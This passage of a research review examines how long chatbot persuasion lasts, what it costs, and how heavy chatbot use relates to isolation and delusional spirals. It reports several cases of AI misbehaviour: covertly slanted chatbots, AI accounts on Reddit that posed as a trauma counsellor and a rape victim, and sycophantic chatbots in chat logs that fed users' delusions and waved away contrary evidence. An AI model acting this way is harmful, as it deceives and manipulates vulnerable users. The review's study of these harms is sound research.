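Before the main trial, the researchers used the same platform for a shorter test that gives better evidence on persistence. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had a hidden instruction to argue to half of them that social media benefits mental health and presented both benefits and harms to the rest. The one-sided version moved attitudes 0.168 SD towards the view it argued for. The effect was 0.101 SD three weeks later and 0.03 SD after nine weeks, too small by then to distinguish from zero.

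Paying people to discuss the assigned subject thus produced about five times the effect of the eight-week trial. The persuasion was again covert, so secrecy alone evidently did not prevent an effect of this size. The researchers did not preregister this test, and participants took the first survey while the instruction was still active, so some of the early effect may reflect very recent persuasion.

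Effects shrank in other experiments too. Chen and colleagues questioned people five weeks after a chatbot or a video had argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state tuition. Hackenburg and colleagues went back after five to ten months to participants in their experiments with debaters and canvassers, the longest follow-up of the group.

| Study | What tried to persuade people | At first | Later | Share left |
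|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | Chatbot on social media | 0.17 SD | 0.10 SD after 3 weeks | 58% |
| Velez and colleagues | The same chatbot | 0.17 SD | 0.03 SD after 9 weeks | 16% |
| Chen and colleagues | Chatbot on immigration | 0.36 scale points | 0.21 after 5 weeks | 57% |
| Chen and colleagues | Video on immigration | 0.35 scale points | 0.20 after 5 weeks | 56% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | AI on UK policies | 12.9 points | 1.9 after 5–10 months | 14% |
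| Hackenburg and colleagues | Humans on UK policies | 7.3 points | 0.4 after 5–10 months | 5% |

The scale points in the immigration study refer to a five-point scale, while the last two rows use a 0 to 100 scale.

Roughly half the effect seems to last about a month, and very little lasts for most of a year. The effect also appears to fade more slowly over time. If the chatbot's effect on immigration attitudes kept shrinking by 43% every five weeks, less than 1% would remain after ten months. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14% remained, with an interval from about 3% to 26%. The comparison is loose because their issues, models and participants were different. But the effect in the social media test followed a similar pattern. It fell quickly for three weeks, then stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 SD from the fifth week to the eighth.

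The AI's lead over the human persuaders shrank from more than 5 points at first to 1.5 points at the last follow-up, but the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did. Hackenburg and colleagues had reason to expect the AI's effect to fade faster, because its long, rapid messages gave people less time to think of objections, and earlier research suggests that views adopted without much thought tend not to last. In the fundraising experiment, however, neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a measurable influence on how much participants gave when they received another £1 about four and a half months later.

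Conspiracy beliefs may be an exception. In experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), a conversation with GPT-4 reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and the reduction persisted two months later (cited in Linch, 2026, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*). The effect may have lasted because the chatbot was moving people toward a view already found in most newspapers and shared by many of their acquaintances. If so, everyday contact with other people may have helped sustain the new view. The specific evidence in these conversations may also have been more memorable than arguments about policy.

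### Forgetting or friends

The follow-ups don't show whether people drifted back because friends argued with them, as Festinger's theory predicts, or because they forgot, as Zaller's predicts. The effects of the chatbot and the video shrank by almost the same proportion over five weeks, which suggests forgetting, but friends who disagreed about immigration would have argued against both messages.

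There are other possible reasons why part of the effect faded. Some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted right after the conversation, then answered honestly later. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that this can't account for effects that last for months, which is fair, but it could still account for the part that faded. News coverage could also have reminded people of opposing arguments.

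In the social media test, the chatbot made participants less inclined to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, and about half of this effect remained eight weeks later. Its effect on whether they thought heavy use harms young people had fallen by more than half. Correction by friends could explain this difference, since many people have friends with opinions about teenagers and phones, but few have friends who correct their impression of what scientists think. However, the difference was small enough to be chance, and people might simply remember a claim about scientists better.

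Correction and forgetting can also affect beliefs differently. Someone who forgets a chatbot's arguments should return roughly to their original view. Learning that the arguments were false might leave them believing the chatbot's claim less than they did before the conversation, as happened to misled participants when a second chatbot corrected the first in the experiments by Costello and colleagues. If researchers found that people with sceptical friends often believed the claim less a month later than they had before the conversation, forgetting could not explain it.

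A stronger test would randomly assign who discusses the subject with a friend. Each participant would first name a friend, and researchers would ask for the friend's opinion without telling the participant. Everyone would then talk with a chatbot, either about the subject or, in a comparison group, about something harmless. The researchers would ask half of each group to discuss the subject with their friend over the next week and the other half to discuss something unrelated. If people who discussed the subject returned to their original opinions faster, that would show that friends made a difference. Researchers could then use the friends' opinions to check whether the effect depended on the friend disagreeing with the chatbot.

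To test for forgetting, the same study could send some participants a short reminder of the chatbot's arguments just before the last survey. The reminder should restore much of the effect if people had merely forgotten the arguments, but less if friends had persuaded them that the arguments were wrong.

Such a study would have to be large. Suppose a 10-point shift shrinks after a month to 4 points among people who do not discuss the subject and to 2 points among people who do. If answers typically vary by 15 points after accounting for people's earlier views, researchers would need about 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only half of those asked to talk to a friend did so, the expected difference would halve and researchers would need about 3,500 per group. These numbers are invented, but they help explain why nobody has yet separated the effect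 of talking to friends from ordinary forgetting by adding a question or two to a follow-up survey.

### Adding the cost of reaching people

Persistence matters only for people who receive the argument. Chen and colleagues accounted for this by including the cost of getting voters' attention. They estimated that a campaign would have to pay $48 to $74 to persuade one voter with a chatbot, compared with $100 with traditional methods.

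Such a figure depends on both steps, as a rough calculation shows. Their first experiment raised support for in-state tuition by about 13 percentage points, so a campaign would need about eight conversations to gain each additional supporter. At $48 to $74 per supporter, it could spend only about $6 to $10 on each conversation. If recruiting someone for a conversation cost $30, each additional supporter would cost about $230, and the chatbot would be much worse value than advertising.

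More persuasive models would lower the cost per supporter gained. The four newer chatbots that Chen, Kalla and Le tested in 2026 raised support for the same policy by about 20 percentage points. At $6 to $10 per conversation, an effect of that size would mean a cost of roughly $30 to $50 per supporter. Fading would not change which method is cheaper, because the effects of the chatbot and the video faded at almost the same rate.

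The estimate also doesn't show whether chatbot persuasion can be scaled up. A campaign with enough money can buy more television advertising, but it may soon run out of people willing to discuss immigration with a chatbot. Chen and colleagues concluded in 2025 that chatbots did not have substantially greater potential for large-scale persuasion than existing methods, but they expected the risk to grow as more people used chatbots.

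Political conversations with general-purpose chatbots are rare. In the last week of September 2026, elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of Americans' conversations with Claude, and requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01%, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. Politics, public policy and social issues, broadly defined, came up in about 5.75%. On the researchers' own platform, about 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterm elections.

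However, a small share of conversations can reach a much larger share of people. In the eight-week trial, participants had about 65 conversations each with the chatbot. It mentioned basic income in 3.4% of conversations, but those mentions reached 60% of participants. If the mentions had been spread evenly, they would have reached nearly 90%. Real political conversations are probably even more concentrated, because a few very interested people have many of them. Those people also tend to have the firmest opinions, so the conversations that are easiest to start may be among the least likely to change anyone's mind.

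Close ties could make people harder for a chatbot to reach, since a voter who normally asks her sister about ballot measures gives it fewer chances to persuade her.

### Where the influence should have shown up

Several writers have asked why such persuasive systems have had so little visible influence. Simon thinks the ability to persuade is easier to achieve than getting someone's attention or changing a view they already hold. He expects these two difficulties to limit both harmful and beneficial persuasion.

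In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) finds hardly any effects of AI persuasion outside the laboratory. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 midterm elections. Republicans did about 90% of this spending and lost badly. He argues that if the advertisements had changed many minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

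The election result is weak evidence about chatbots because an advertisement made with AI's help, unlike a chatbot, cannot answer a viewer's objections. The result also combines every influence on the vote. If AI had moved voters 1 point toward Republicans while other events moved them 5 points toward Democrats, the polls would have missed by the same 4 points.

His evidence on text messages is more relevant. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that 1.7% of those it targeted replied at all, and that only 10% to 20% of these stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is between two and three people in every thousand. A conversation does not need to last an hour to change someone's mind, so a more generous calculation would count everyone who replied. If each of them had moved as people did in the overt conversation about basic income, support would have risen by

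0.017 × 21 ≈ 0.36 percentage points

among the voters targeted. That could decide a very close race, but the real effect was probably much smaller. Many of those who replied must have left early, and voters know more about candidates than about basic income.

Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. In OpenAI's first report, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads, and some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. These operations used older models and mostly published posts, so they are better evidence about whether strangers pay attention to propaganda than about what happens in a private chat.

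Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, reaches a more cautious conclusion from similar evidence. Laboratory results suggest that AI is at least as persuasive as professionals, but its influence on the world looks smaller than that would imply. Linch gives more weight to this real-world influence and, with moderate uncertainty, rates current systems between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional. Because the rating also includes building relationships, attracting attention and deceiving people, it is compatible with a chatbot beating champion debaters at changing opinions in a conversation.

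Linch also describes AI persuading people outside a paid survey. Researchers in Zurich covertly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The AI accounts changed users' minds often enough to rank at about the 98th percentile of the forum's members. In an earlier evaluation by OpenAI, contractors rated arguments by the same model, GPT-4o, at only about the 78th percentile.

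The AI persuaded people in public, where other users could object to anything it wrote, so it did not need privacy to succeed. But the forum's members had asked strangers to argue with them, so the AI already had their attention. They were probably more open to persuasion than most people, because they invited arguments and announced when a comment had changed their view. The AI's accounts also lied about who they were. One posed as a trauma counsellor and another as a rape victim, and neither the person the AI was trying to persuade nor the other users could check these claims.

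The low overall influence is consistent with the eight-week trial. Most people rarely argue about politics with a chatbot, which explains much of the gap between effects in the laboratory and in ordinary life, even if friends offer no protection. People who do have such conversations may still be persuaded. If a chatbot persuaded 1% of voters as strongly as the overt conversation did, a fifth of them might change sides, but the total vote would shift by only about 0.2 percentage points, which no poll would detect.

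### Repeated use and more capable models

A person may talk to a chatbot hundreds of times in a year, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that researchers should test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the persuasive effect. Repetition could matter a great deal even if the effect of each conversation fades substantially. For example, if each conversation moved someone by 10 points and 57% of any change remained five weeks later, a second conversation at that point would bring the total from 5.7 to 15.7 points. With a conversation every five weeks, the person would eventually fluctuate between about 13 and 23 points from where they started.

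That assumes the tenth conversation is as persuasive as the first, which seems unlikely once a user has heard the main arguments. The eight-week trial found no growth in the effect across its weekly surveys, and participants who had more of the persuasive conversations did not change their views more. But the trial tested repeated brief mentions, not an overt conversation every few weeks. Velez and colleagues also cancelled the follow-up that would have measured how long the effect of even one overt conversation lasted, because the effect of the covert version was so small.

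Commercial chatbots often remember earlier exchanges and adjust their replies to the user. Velez and colleagues think a chatbot might gain more trust and become more persuasive as it becomes familiar. They cite *Tailored to you* (Akbulut and colleagues, 2026), which studied the effects of personalising language models over time, as one reason. Participants in Velez and colleagues' own study had only about four weeks to get used to the platform before the slanted version began. Average trust rose a little in that time, but four weeks was probably too short for many people to start treating the chatbot as a confidant.

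Better arguments alone would not remove Simon's bottleneck, because people still have to hear them. But Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, expects that AI could soon exceed the most persuasive humans, and includes in persuasion the ability to form lasting relationships, direct people's attention and change what they think others believe. A system that was good at these things would give people reasons to start conversations and keep coming back, so greater capability would increase exposure as well as acceptance.

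Linch has so far seen little sign of this. People in industries that depend on persuasion seem to use AI about as much as other office workers do, while software engineers, whose AI tools perform at a professional level, use it far more. Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI can fully automate AI research.

For close ties, the most troubling of these possibilities may be an AI that changes what people think others believe. If a chatbot persuaded a user that most of her friends had quietly changed their minds, it could weaken the protection she gets from imagining their reactions, without contacting any of them. The false impression would last until she asked one of them.

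## Trials, chat logs and case reports of long-term chatbot use

A user can check what her friends think only if she still talks to them. People with few friends might turn to chatbots for company, so those with the least protection would have the most conversations. Heavy use might also reduce the time people spend with friends, gradually weakening the protection they started with. Researchers have studied both possibilities with surveys, trials lasting several weeks and records of real conversations, but hardly any of these studies measured persuasion.

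### Who uses chatbots for company

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented characters such as romantic partners, mentors and figures from fiction. The survey asked how many close friends and relatives each person had, which is a fairly direct measure of social embeddedness.

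People with smaller networks were more likely to give companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, and they told the chatbots more about themselves, but they did not use them more intensively overall. The difference in reasons was small. About 12% of the sample named companionship, and a network one standard deviation smaller raised that share by roughly 3 percentage points.

The result also depended on how the researchers identified companionship. When they classified participants' descriptions of their relationship with a chatbot, 51% mentioned something like a friend, companion or partner. The link between these descriptions and network size narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers found no sign of a link in the chat histories that 237 people donated, although the estimate was imprecise. Perhaps people with many friends also use chatbots for company but are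 less likely to describe it that way.

The survey included only Character.AI users, so it can't show whether isolated people are more likely to start using chatbots. It does suggest that isolated users confide more. That gives a chatbot more material for tailoring its arguments, but tailoring added at most 1 point of persuasion in the large UK experiments. A bigger concern may be that someone who confides in a chatbot starts to care what it thinks of them. The survey did not test whether such users were easier to persuade.

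Zhang and colleagues also found lower well-being among people who used chatbots mainly for companionship, particularly if they used them intensively. However, the well-being questions covered loneliness, social support and belonging, so lonely people would have scored low regardless of their chatbot use. People with small social networks also had lower well-being. This link was not detectably weaker among those who used chatbots for companionship, although it should have been if chatbots were making up for a lack of friends.

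### Four weeks with ChatGPT

A trial can better show whether chatbots change people's social lives, because researchers decide how participants use them. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that MIT and OpenAI ran jointly. The researchers asked 981 people to talk with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

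The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three modes (text, a neutral, professional voice, or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of topic. Some participants could discuss whatever they liked. Others received a daily prompt that was either personal, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for, or impersonal, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. Participants rated their loneliness from 1 to 4 and their contact with family, friends and others from 0 to 5, so the researchers could distinguish feeling lonely from seeing less of people.

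| Comparison | Loneliness | Socializing | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the trial with the start | Slightly lower | Slightly lower | No group without a chatbot |
| Voice with text | Slightly lower | No clear difference | Random assignment, adjusted for time spent |
| Personal topics with free choice | Slightly higher | No reported difference | Random assignment, adjusted for time spent |
| More daily use with less | Higher | Lower | Participants' own choices |

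People worried about displacement tend to cite the last row, which shows only a correlation. People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier and socialized less, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely and social they were at the start. Long conversations may have replaced time with friends, but someone who quarrelled with a friend in the second week, for example, would also have had more free evenings and more reason to talk to a chatbot.

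The changes over the whole month are no better evidence that chatbot use had an effect. Every participant used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not separate its influence from that of holidays or the time of year.

The comparisons between modes and topics could also be biased despite random assignment, because the researchers adjusted for daily use, which differed between the groups. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. Someone who used text for six minutes a day was therefore keener than most text users, while someone who used the expressive voice for that long was about average. If keen users were becoming lonelier for some unrelated reason, text would look worse than voice even if the mode made no difference. Adjusting for loneliness at the start removes only part of this problem. The differences between modes were also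 tiny, at less than 0.1 SD.

Fang and colleagues made many further comparisons, a few of which concern close ties. Among people who had socialized little to begin with, personal conversations with the chatbot were associated with less socializing. People who saw the chatbot as a friend also socialized less, but they rated it only at the end of the trial, when they might already have started spending less time with other people.

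Automated classifiers labeled about 23% of the chatbot's text messages as reminding users of the value of human connection and about 15% as suggesting a social activity. A chatbot that regularly does this could help people keep the social ties that might later protect them from its mistakes.

Participants averaged 5.3 minutes of chatbot use a day, barely more than the researchers had asked for, and the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for several hours every night.

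### After a flattering conversation

Chatbots could also weaken the protection that friends provide, even if people spend as much time with their friends as before, by making them less willing to discuss things with those friends or less satisfied when they do. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, tested this with chatbots that differed in how readily they agreed with the user. The sycophantic version supported the user's views and reasoning, while the neutral version presented several perspectives without taking a side.

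In one experiment, 592 people described a personal situation and named a friend, partner or relative they would normally ask about it. They then discussed the situation with one of the two chatbots. Those who used the sycophantic one expected to need more effort to make the person they had named understand them (by 0.18 SD) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (by 0.26 SD).

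That second result gives some support to the idea that a chat can leave people with less reason to raise a subject with friends. But the experiment recorded only what people expected, and some may have raised the subject with their partner that evening anyway.

The researchers then randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, and followed them for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship. At the end, people with the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They also had a weaker preference for taking personal advice from friends and family over the AI, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other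 people.

This is better evidence than a correlation with hours of use, because the researchers controlled which chatbot people used. Still, satisfaction was an exploratory measure and the difference was small. The main comparison was between two chatbots, so it measures the added effect of flattery rather than the effect of regular chatbot use. Ibrahim and colleagues also chose situations where users might be about to do something unwise, and uncritical support should make the most difference there.

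The researchers checked whether people with stronger social networks were less affected, as would be expected if social ties protect people from a flattering chatbot. Network strength did not detectably change any of the study's main outcomes, including the shift towards asking AI for advice. Like most tests of moderators, this one could have missed a modest difference. Still, the result does not support the idea that only isolated people start to treat a chatbot like a close friend.

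People may also seek out such a chatbot. When another 500 participants tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, far more than the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

### How often politics comes up

None of these trials was about politics, and most real conversations aren't either. Velez and colleagues took their figures on voting questions from Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), which analysed 250,000 conversations with Claude from a single week. Other analyses of Claude conversations give quite different figures for the share that is political, depending on the date and on what counts as political.

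| Period | What the analysis counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, most of the year | Election-related use, all products | Under 0.5% |
| 2024, weeks before the US election | The same | Just over 1% |
| April and May 2026 | US conversations mainly about politics | About 0.5% |
| One week in late September 2026 | US conversations touching on politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| The same week | US conversations about elections or voting | 0.51% |
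| Election Day 2026 | US conversations touching on politics | About 10% |
| Election Day 2026 | US conversations about elections or voting | More than 5% |

The figures for 2024 come from Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024), and those for Election Day from its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Voting came up about ten times as often on Election Day as in the sample week, so an average over a quiet month would badly understate how many chances a chatbot has to influence voters just before they decide.

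The spring figure comes from outside researchers at Free Systems, who analysed data released by Anthropic. In *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, they also used the timing of primaries to estimate how much an election increases such conversations. In eight states with May primaries, the political share of conversations rose from about 0.4% in April to 0.5%, while it barely changed in 22 states that voted later. An election also gives friends more reason to talk about politics, so they may have more chances to object in the same weeks that chatbots have more chances to persuade.

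Friends may be less able to help with obscure contests. Most people who asked Claude about the midterms wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood, but Anthropic found that people were much more likely to want help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures. Newspapers often barely cover these contests, and some people may be asking a chatbot because nobody they know has an answer.

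Users asked directly for a recommendation in only about one in 50 of the conversations about elections in the sample week. That is roughly 25 conversations at most, so the exact share is uncertain. Similarly, in the analysis by Free Systems, only 3% of political conversations ended in advice. However, a chatbot's choice of facts can still change the mind of a user who asks only for information.

Outsiders have trouble checking any of these shares. In a pilot programme with external researchers, each researcher writes a question, Claude answers it for every conversation, and the researcher sees only categories and percentages (Anthropic, 2026). Small changes in the question's wording can put conversations in the wrong category, and nobody can read the originals to catch the error. Some questions that worked well when external teams tested them on a public set of chats produced misleading categories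 for Claude conversations.

The shares are also of conversations rather than of users. The published figures do not show how many friends a user has, whether she discussed the answer with any of them, or whether it changed her vote. They cover only one company's chatbot, whose users may differ from those of other chatbots.

### Nineteen users who came to believe false things

Full chat logs contain much more detail but cover very few people. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users. A delusional spiral is a long series of exchanges in which a user's false beliefs and a chatbot's replies build on each other. The logs averaged more than 20,000 messages per user, while conversations in the UK persuasion experiments averaged seven turns.

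Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers advertised for volunteers who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They obtained other logs through the Human Line Project, which supports people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, and journalists referred some participants whose stories they had investigated. The researchers then excluded logs that were not in English, were hard to process or showed no signs of delusion. All 19 users showed delusional thinking because the researchers selected for it, so the study does not measure how common such thinking is.

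An AI model labelled the messages using 28 categories, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. The model's labels matched the majority judgment of human raters about 78% of the time, so the following percentages are approximate. About 15% of users' messages showed delusional thinking. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way, and in about 37% the chatbot attributed great significance to the user or to what they were discussing. Most of the conversations used GPT-4o, and newer models may behave differently.

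In 3.6% of messages, the chatbot told users that other people admired them or would in the future. One user was told they would be interviewed, validated, eventually trusted and then "probably heavily recruited". This is a small precedent for Linch's worry about AI changing what people think others believe, although nobody had told these chatbots to do it.

Moore and colleagues summarize three of the logs. In one, the user came to believe that AI was sentient, that OpenAI was committing genocide and that killing its employees was therefore necessary. The user also expressed love for the chatbot, felt watched, and died by suicide while exchanging messages with it.

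Another user, who engaged in sexual roleplay with a chatbot, asked it for a text that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards. The user pasted this text into one conversation after another and kept revising it. The chatbot replied that the text had caused "emergent behavior" and that the user had built a kind of scaffolding for consciousness. A new chat might have interrupted this idea, but the user reintroduced it each time.

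The third user discussed the drug DMT, mistaken psychiatric diagnoses and supposed discoveries in mathematics and physics. Later, this person tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet who would unite figures from several religions.

### Who else knew

None of the three summaries mentions a friend, relative or clinician. The 28 categories include users saying that they feel alone and chatbots claiming to understand users better than anyone else does, but none covers a user telling another person about the conversations, or anyone objecting. Even a complete log would include an argument with a user's sister only if the user mentioned it in the chat.

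Other people found out at some point, because users or their relatives gave the logs to the researchers. It is unknown whether they knew while the beliefs were forming or only after the harm had occurred. The third user's church would have needed members, and two of the 19 users felt they had to share their discoveries with the media, security agencies or scientists. These plans could have exposed the ideas to sceptics, but it is not clear from the summary whether anyone joined the church or challenged its founder.

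Something must also have interrupted many of these spirals, since people who volunteered as victims of a chatbot had evidently stopped trusting at least part of what it told them. It could have been a friend, a doctor, an article or another chatbot, but message counts cannot show which. Moore and colleagues interviewed many of the same people for separate research, and asking those people what first made them doubt the chatbot would be a better way to find out.

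The way people entered the sample makes the role of close ties especially hard to judge. Someone who still believes they have discovered faster-than-light travel has no reason to join a support group. People without friends or relatives may be less likely to realise that anything is wrong, or to have someone who can hand over their chat logs after their death. The sample could therefore overrepresent people who had help.

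Clinicians' records would miss some of the same people. Moore and colleagues cite Olsen and colleagues' review of psychiatrists' case notes, which identified 38 patients for whom a chatbot might have played a harmful role. In each case a professional learned about the chatbot, but isolated people may never reach a psychiatrist if nobody urges them to seek help.

Without a comparison group, even detailed information about the 19 users' friends would be hard to interpret. Suppose 12 of them, or 63%, had lived alone. That would suggest that living alone is a risk only if the share were lower among people who used chatbots just as heavily but did not become deluded. Moore and colleagues suggest that extreme time spent chatting may be a sign of social isolation, but someone who lives with a concerned spouse can also chat all night.

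The order of events is also uncertain. Conversations tended to continue for more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. The chatbot's affection may have kept users talking, or users who were already attached may have both prompted the affection and stayed longer. Similarly, a user might lose touch with friends because of a delusion, become deluded partly because no friend was there to object, or develop a psychiatric illness that causes both. Moore and colleagues had no official diagnoses to help separate these possibilities. They do report that some users' beliefs badly damaged their relationships, so finding that someone is isolated after a delusional spiral is poor evidence that they were isolated before it.

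### When nobody meant to persuade

Unlike in the persuasion experiments, no campaign or researcher had chosen a false belief for the chatbot to promote in these cases. Users often brought an idea, and the chatbot praised and extended it. One participant started out using a chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of a character.

In such a conversation, the chatbot is more like a like-minded friend than an opponent in a debate, and its agreement can make the user's opinion harder to change. A warning that a chatbot may try to change people's minds would probably do little for a user it keeps agreeing with.

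Friends could try to rebut a few claims after a single persuasive chat, but after a chatbot has agreed with a user for months, they might have to compete with a relationship. If the user took their objections back to the chatbot, it could reply to each one. Moore and colleagues found that the chatbots sometimes dismissed or explained away evidence against a user's beliefs.

People may stay attached to a chatbot even after learning that it is unreliable. One participant had realised that the chatbot might have lied, but wrote to it that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight". A friend who pointed out the chatbot's errors would have told this person something they already suspected.
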